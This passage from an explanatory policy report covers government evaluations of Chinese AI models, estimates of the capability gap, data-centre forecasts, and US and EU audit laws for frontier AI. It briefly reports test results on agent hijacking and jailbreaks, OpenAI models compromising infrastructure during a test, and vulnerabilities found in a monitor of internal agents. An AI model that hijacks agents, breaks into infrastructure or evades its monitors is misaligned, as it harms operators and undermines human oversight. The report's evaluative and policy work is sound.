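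The October disclosures had the clearest effect on the government. The Accord does not require notifying regulators or set deadlines for reporting. Within weeks of the disclosures, Clayton was citing the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The incident was fairly harmless, but it may have had this effect partly because it involved the government's own website.

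There is some evidence that these admissions were believed across rival camps. In April Altman had complained of "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, but by September he agreed with Amodei, his main competitor, that the companies needed to pace frontier development. Politicians from both parties also treated the break-ins as real. But Hugging Face had found the attack independently, so people didn't have to take OpenAI's word for it. The evidence can also still be read in two ways. OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for customers, so a sceptic can still say that the conditions were artificial.

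Critics complain that the admissions produced only voluntary measures, and as of early December they are mostly right about the government. OpenAI's delays were costly but also voluntary, and the company can end them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract very large majorities after the November elections. He also notes that Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

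Another objection is that talk of danger serves large companies, which can afford rules that would crush smaller rivals. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for such a "moat". This doesn't explain the admissions well, since OpenAI hardly needed to reveal its missed warnings to lobby for regulation. It doesn't fit the Accord very well either, because the agreement binds nobody outside the six companies and so imposes no costs on smaller competitors. The objection is more serious for laws like those Amodei proposed, if they applied the same expensive tests to companies much smaller than Anthropic.

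## How are assessments used in arguments over China and AI infrastructure?

Opponents of binding AI rules often warn that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Evaluators can try to measure that lead, but much of the official evidence comes from the US government, which wants American companies to win. Similarly, many of the forecasts used in arguments about data centres come from companies that want to build them.

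### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose model R1 alarmed American investors and officials in January 2025. Its models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and modify them and run them on their own computers. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to study leading Chinese models, including how far they follow Communist Party talking points.

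CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main findings:

| Subject | Finding |
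|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task |
| Jailbreaking | With a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
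| Propaganda | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). LaHood already supported the ban before the report, having co-sponsored the bill in February, but the report may have helped him persuade colleagues.

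Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with the usual restrictions removed, called CAISI's report a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He complained that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models. It had in fact included one, gpt-oss, but one is too few for a good comparison. Testing several more, such as Meta's Llama, would have helped show whether DeepSeek's weak safeguards had to do with China or are common in open models.

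Hartford also objected that nobody can reproduce results from private benchmarks. This is true, but keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them. His better point is that someone who runs DeepSeek's model on their own computer sends no data to China, while someone who uses the company's app does. But the hijacking and jailbreaking results matter in both cases, because they concern how the model itself responds.

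The cost finding was the most likely to go out of date. Axios identifies the cheaper American model as GPT-5-mini. But DeepSeek had released newer models in the previous few weeks and cut its prices by more than half, according to a report on the evaluation carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. If a task cost $1.00 with V3.1 and $0.65 with GPT-5-mini, halving DeepSeek's price would cut the cost to $0.50, about 23 percent less than the American model. CAISI could hardly have tested such new models, but its claim that DeepSeek cost more may have been out of date when it was published.

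### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI's next results supported Lutnick's message less. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It also found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. How much propaganda a model appears to repeat therefore depends heavily on the language of the test.

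In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It also found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would have had little reason to publish the cost finding if it wanted only to flatter American companies.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported mixed results for the Chinese company's open model. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to help develop working attacks on software when the request didn't sound malicious. Anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards, so CAISI treats the refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

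Later that month, the American and British evaluators tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a test of exploit development, Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks. The best American models did so in about 20.

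The evaluators' conclusion that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the frontier is accurate but leaves out how quickly the model had advanced. UK AISI had earlier measured an average of 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on this test. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before April.

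Both July reports came out after the reported June order to stop publishing, so the order didn't stop all of CAISI's work on Chinese models. But CAISI did stop publishing results on propaganda and censorship, according to press reports cited by Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department whether it would test future Chinese models for both. He belongs to the opposing party, but the question is fair because the Action Plan specifically asked for such tests.

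### How far behind are Chinese models?

In April 2026, Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that China had nearly closed the gap in model performance, citing Stanford's annual AI Index. A few weeks later, The Decoder published *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which cited CAISI. The two articles relied on different measures.

Futurism quotes Stanford's finding that the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March, based on scores from the voting website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the best models score around 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would not change the expected share of votes, but it would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent. Voters may also miss differences that matter on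 harder tasks.

CAISI's estimate uses item response theory, a method from school testing, to give each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

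CAISI's estimate of how far V4 lags depends on which tests are included. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. V4 almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where both had nearly perfect scores, but it solved 32 percent of the hacking challenges, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included private tests, although a different weighting could have changed the estimate.

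Other estimates compare open models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. These estimates are still relevant to China because most of the leading open models in 2026 have been Chinese. In May, Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimated the gap from an index of many benchmarks. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AISI, estimated the gap for hacking alone.

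| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | About 4 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

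Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap and CAISI's estimate of eight months are closer than they look. Edwards and Emberson count an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of simulated resamplings of the data. This low threshold favors the open model, and noisier data would make the gap look shorter. If they require the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grows to six months. They also describe the difference in scores as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

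UK AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. It also says its results don't predict whether open models will match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. All of these estimates measure how long ago the best models performed as well as the followers do now, but the followers could take more or less time than that to reach today's frontier.

The measured gap can also overstate or understate the difference that matters for a particular purpose. Companies sometimes keep their best models private, so the lead inside the laboratories may be longer. But CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal who uses an open model today may therefore give up less capability than the scores indicate.

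### One gap, opposite conclusions

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that it "shines a spotlight on the limits" of these controls. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that the controls now mattered even more, and estimated that DeepSeek's V3 model performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older. In May, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the controls a failure.

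Both men have an interest in the answer, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Settling their dispute would require knowing how large the gap would have been without the controls, and nobody has measured that. Futurism reports that private investment in AI last year was $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That difference might explain a lag of several months even if China could buy every chip it wanted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. His statement is more direct evidence that the controls hurt, although he would also benefit if the United States lifted them.

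Some also cite a small gap as a reason to move faster. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", in a submission that also asked for relief from state AI laws. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, made a similar case the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" over data centres and approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. When the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 appeared the week after Sacks' comments, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited it as proof that America was still ahead.

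Sacks's argument depends on how much a rule would slow development. A 30-day review before each release delays every release by a month, but the delays don't add up, because a company can work on its next model during the review. The review would therefore shorten a public lead of four to eight months by one month. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei later suggested could delay the start of every new generation, so its delays could add up. Sacks's objection about China is much stronger against that proposal than against a short review.

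UK AISI treats the gap as the time defenders have to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A shorter gap gives defenders a reason to improve security faster, whatever the government does about regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 465* (2026) that most AI policy assumes a few companies control the strongest models, and that releases like Kimi K3 undermine this assumption. Anthropic sells closed models and might gain from worry about open ones, but his point holds for any rule that works by controlling access.

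A lead in capability also doesn't guarantee a lead in the market. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are increasingly winning customers worldwide with lower prices.

### What a data centre is worth

Supporters of new data centres also point to jobs. The Data Center Coalition, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, paid the accounting firm PwC for a study published in 2025. PwC estimated that the industry supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023, about 600,000 of them in the industry itself. The rest were at suppliers or at businesses where these workers spent their wages.

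This is a standard method, but it counts gross effects. An electrician's job wiring a data centre counts as supported even if she would otherwise have wired a hospital. The total doesn't measure how many jobs would disappear if a town refused a data centre, or how many a tax break would create.

In 2024, the Virginia legislature's research body studied the data centre industry in the state, which has more data centres than any other. It estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia, and found that most of the economic benefit came from construction. A typical large data centre employed only about 50 people once it was running. These findings don't contradict PwC's, which cover the whole country, but they are more useful to a town council deciding on a single data centre because they separate temporary work from permanent jobs.

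### The Texas queue

Texas has welcomed data centres with tax exemptions, but in August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for connecting them to the grid until auditors had examined a queue of about 474 gigawatts of requests. The queue was more than five times the main Texas grid's record demand of about 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023.

A request for power is a forecast by an applicant with a stake in the outcome, and asking for too much costs little. A developer that wants one gigawatt but hasn't chosen a site can apply in four places and add four gigawatts to the queue. Some applicants have no customer and hope to sell land that comes with a grid connection. Others ask at the start for all the power they might need after years of expansion. A 2025 Texas law requires large users to disclose any duplicate requests they have made in the state, show that they control the site and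 pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. That fee is tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that a gigawatt data centre costs.

Even projects that get built tend to use less power than they requested. In 2025 the grid operator, ERCOT, found that connected data centres were drawing only about half of what they had asked for. On the generous assumption that every project goes ahead, applying that discount to the whole queue would still leave 237 gigawatts, nearly three times the peak demand record set in 2023.

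If planners build for the full queue, other customers may have to pay for power lines that nobody needs, but if they discount it too heavily, Texas could run short of electricity. The companies that own the lines have a financial interest in building more, because regulators let them earn a return on what they build.

Auditors can find duplicate requests and applicants without land or money, but they can't tell how many of the serious projects will go ahead. That depends on future demand for AI, which even the developers are guessing at.

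## Which rules would make assessments more trustworthy?

By December 2026 three American states and the European Union had laws on how developers assess frontier models, and researchers had proposed stricter arrangements that no government had adopted. An assessor's independence depends on who pays it, chooses it, decides what it checks and controls what it publishes, and on how much access it gets. Most of the new rules deal with only some of these factors.

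### Required publication

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior scholars how California should govern powerful AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in response in June 2025, took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should require companies to publish information about their systems and should have independent parties verify the companies' claims. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside evaluators who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release. They based their argument partly on the history of older industries. Tobacco companies publicly disputed that smoking caused cancer despite having internal evidence that it did. Exxon's scientists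 forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company stressed how uncertain it was.

The tobacco case is a better argument for publication than for audits, because the companies' private research was sound and the public would have benefited from seeing it. In the Mississippi locks case, officials had tampered with the analysis itself. Publishing a tampered analysis helps only if outsiders can check it.

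California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly requires AI developers to publish safety information. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 follows much of the scholars' advice, since it also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But it doesn't require outside assessment, and a developer can lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators. Buyers in Milgrom's model would hold that against the developer, so the rule depends on readers being as sceptical as those buyers.

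New York's RAISE Act requires nearly the same documents. Under both laws, large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the differences. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents and requires large developers to file a statement of their major owners every two years. The law sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting and publication requirements without a new law. New York was still considering annual outside audits in June 2025, but the final law doesn't require them. An amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. Enforcement starts in January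 2027.

### Required audits

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, was signed in July 2026 and is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, developers with over $500 million in revenue must hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the developer still picks and pays the auditor.

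These bans might not stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic. The two companies promote AI tools together, but the law doesn't define "financial interest", and a court might decide it means only something like owning shares.

SB 315 gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. One objection is that this access could help somebody steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The bill therefore lets developers require auditors to work on site and bar them from removing materials. Developers can also restrict note taking, which could make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding later.

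The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) tells clients that the audit report also goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but the law only requires the developer to send them the redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, though it must have a reason, such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify what it removed as far as that reason allows. An official who suspected that a developer had removed too much would still have no easy way to check.

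Cooley also warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. Companies that follow this advice too eagerly might be less candid in the records they give auditors.

A more basic problem is that the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law's section on frameworks, which mostly requires a developer to write a framework, publish it and follow it. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail but doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the thresholds are sensible. Such an audit would probably have caught xAI releasing Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised. But a developer whose thresholds were much too high could pass every year, and the public would hear that an independent auditor had found it compliant.

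Critics also doubt that there are enough auditors. The technology trade group CCIA argued that no credible audit industry exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Daniel Didech, an Illinois lawmaker, replied in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Both may be right. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, which is mainly what Illinois requires, but few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

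The objection that audits cost too much is weaker, because a $5 million audit would be at most 1 percent of a covered company's revenue and smaller companies are exempt. But the exemption also means that a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a dangerous model without ever needing an audit.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Amendments on auditors' qualifications, audit contents and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Consulting the companies makes sense because they know what an auditor would need to see, but it also means that a company helped shape the rules for choosing its own auditor, as people who worry about regulatory capture would expect.

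### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so readers would know how much an auditor had to take on trust. Higher levels require more access and cover more of the company.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can conclude | Practical now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if that information is accurate | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
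| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks as it claims, barring serious deception | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | The same with more confidence, though some deception could remain possible | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to check the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

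The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. SecureBio's four days with Astra would be AAL-1 at best. METR's investigation at OpenAI included conversations with staff but relied on records OpenAI supplied, so it wouldn't rule out deception either.

These levels would be useful in any audit law, because "independently audited" can otherwise mean almost anything. But an auditor in Illinois could have excellent access, reach AAL-2, and establish only that the company had followed a weak framework. Readers would therefore need to know what the auditor was asked to check, as well as the level.

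Audits also go out of date, because a developer can change a model or its safeguards within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that every finding list the conditions under which it is valid and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Under a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, several new models could come out between reports.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could get more business if audits became compulsory. The levels don't obviously favour those organizations, since AAL-1 describes their best current work in rather unflattering terms.

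### Registered and designated auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as experts, but neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

Under the final text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law without registering, starting in January 2029. Registration isn't a state endorsement. Registered auditors can't audit their own work, or take on a client if a business relationship would impair their independence. They must also wait 12 months before assigning someone to audit a former employer if that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

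Individual auditors also can't negotiate for a job with the company while they work on its audit. If METR's work had been an audit of compliance with state law, this rule would have prohibited the job talks that one METR evaluator had with Anthropic. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them start job talks as soon as the audit ends.

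Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. Those standards are demanding, but Arthur Andersen's auditors were also licensed, and they still approved Enron's misstated accounts.

Auditors must describe the limits of each audit, including any important gaps in their access. SecureBio does this voluntarily, and Illinois doesn't explicitly require it. But auditors only have to give the report to the company they audited, which doesn't have to publish it.

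The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as premature. According to Citizen Portal, it argued that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust". The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", a partial concession to that argument.

The registry could also be expensive for small evaluators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency estimated a 2025 draft of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 100 auditors split a cost of $5 million, each would pay $50,000 a year, which is little for a large accounting firm but a lot for a small nonprofit. The fees could be lower, since the final registry may be cheaper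 to run or more auditors may register.

SB 813 goes further on expertise. By January 2028, the same agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for removing them. It must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. The organizations may accept payment from the company at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the final text, but its summary still mentions a state commission that lawmakers dropped before passing the bill.

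Under SB 813, an audit carried out to a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This gives developers a reason to get audited, but also to prefer a lenient auditor. The main protection against lenient auditing is the state's power to remove an organization's designation, so it matters whether the state ever uses it.

### A regulator that can test

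The European Commission can do more than any of these states. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. By contrast, the American government's testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary for developers.

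The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, a hundred times Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation.

This design best handles the choice of tester, payment and access, because the Commission decides who tests the model and doesn't need the developer's goodwill. But it doesn't provide for routine testing before release. The Commission also needs staff or contractors who can do the work, and it has interests of its own, since it promotes European AI as well as regulating the market.

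Routine outside testing comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the main term, under which signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code has two exceptions:

- The developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if the model is at least about as safe, with regard to that risk, as one that has already gone through the process.
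- It can also go without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Exempting similar models saves scarce evaluators from repeating work, but the developer makes the initial comparison, and an outside test might have shown that the new model was less safe. The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it could also reward a developer for offering terms that good evaluators refuse. For example, an evaluator that turned down four days of testing on principle might help the developer qualify. The Commission could prevent this by asking to see the terms the developer offered.

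Signatories still choose their evaluators, so most outside testing in Europe will probably be much like that elsewhere. The Commission's power to test models itself may matter more as a threat, since a developer has more reason to choose a competent evaluator if the regulator might repeat the test.

### Evaluators inside the company

No law requires embedded evaluators, though Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host them. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An outside test of the finished model could hardly have found them, because they were in Anthropic's own systems.

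*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September, sets out seven questions that any such arrangement must settle, and recommends answers:

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and the model's alignment |
| How do they get information? | Access to systems, staff and documents equal to that of employees with similar work |
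| How long do they stay? | Continuously, if feasible |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body |

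The evaluator would control the report, and the developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would have to publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepted. These terms are better than those METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, and much better than those in the Illinois law, under which the developer makes the redactions and nobody has to explain how they affect the findings.

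Working inside the company also helps with security, since evaluators can examine sensitive systems without the developer having to send them out. But evaluators will come across other secrets by accident, so the proposal includes supervision, background checks and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor.

Evaluators who are continuously on site are more likely to be captured by the company they assess. The proposal cites bank examiners as a precedent for working on site, but their record is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia University to review its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators would help, as would having a second team occasionally repeat their work.

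Under the proposal, particularly serious, unresolved concerns would go to a government body only as embedded assessments mature. Until then, an evaluator that found something alarming would mostly depend on the board to act. The evaluator could publish its concerns in the next quarterly report, but AI companies can release a new model in less than three months.

### Who chooses and pays?

| Design | Who pays? | Who chooses the assessor? | Who decides what to check? | What access? | Who controls publication? |
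|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | No assessor required | No assessor required | Mostly the developer | None required | The developer, which must publish |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | The law, but largely against the developer's own framework | Whatever is reasonably necessary | The developer, which must publish with redactions |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Usually the developer | Developer | Developer and auditor | None guaranteed | No duty to publish audits |
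| European Commission's own tests | Commission | Commission | Commission | Compulsory | Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| Embedded assessment | Depends on the agreement | Developer, in current pledges | At least three agreed areas | Similar to an employee's | Evaluator, with narrow redactions |

The developer chooses its assessor in every design except the Commission's own tests and the publication laws, which don't require an assessor. The White House Accord also leaves the choice to the companies. A ban on fees tied to the result is worth having, but the developer can still hire someone else the next year. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and they still reported what the factories wanted.

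*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage the worst work but wouldn't remove the incentive to please the client.

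Assigning auditors centrally would make assessments more trustworthy. It would require a law that makes developers accept the auditor they are given, a levy to pay a flat fee that covers the work, and a second team to repeat some of the tests. The levy may be the easiest part politically, because New York and Illinois already charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their laws, and American banks have long funded the federal agency that assigns their examiners.

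Finding enough auditors would be harder. Suppose each auditor has a 50 percent chance of a disqualifying tie to each developer, and that these ties are independent of one another. With three qualified auditors and ten developers, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one developer would have no eligible auditor. With eight auditors, the chance falls to about 4 percent. Real ties tend to cluster, which makes the problem worse, so a state starting now might have to accept some conflicts of interest or begin by auditing only a few developers.

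A national scheme would make better use of the small pool of testers than separate state schemes. In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* called federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term, and by early December Congress had not made AI testing compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems could not release them without taking part, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would no longer choose their own testers. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
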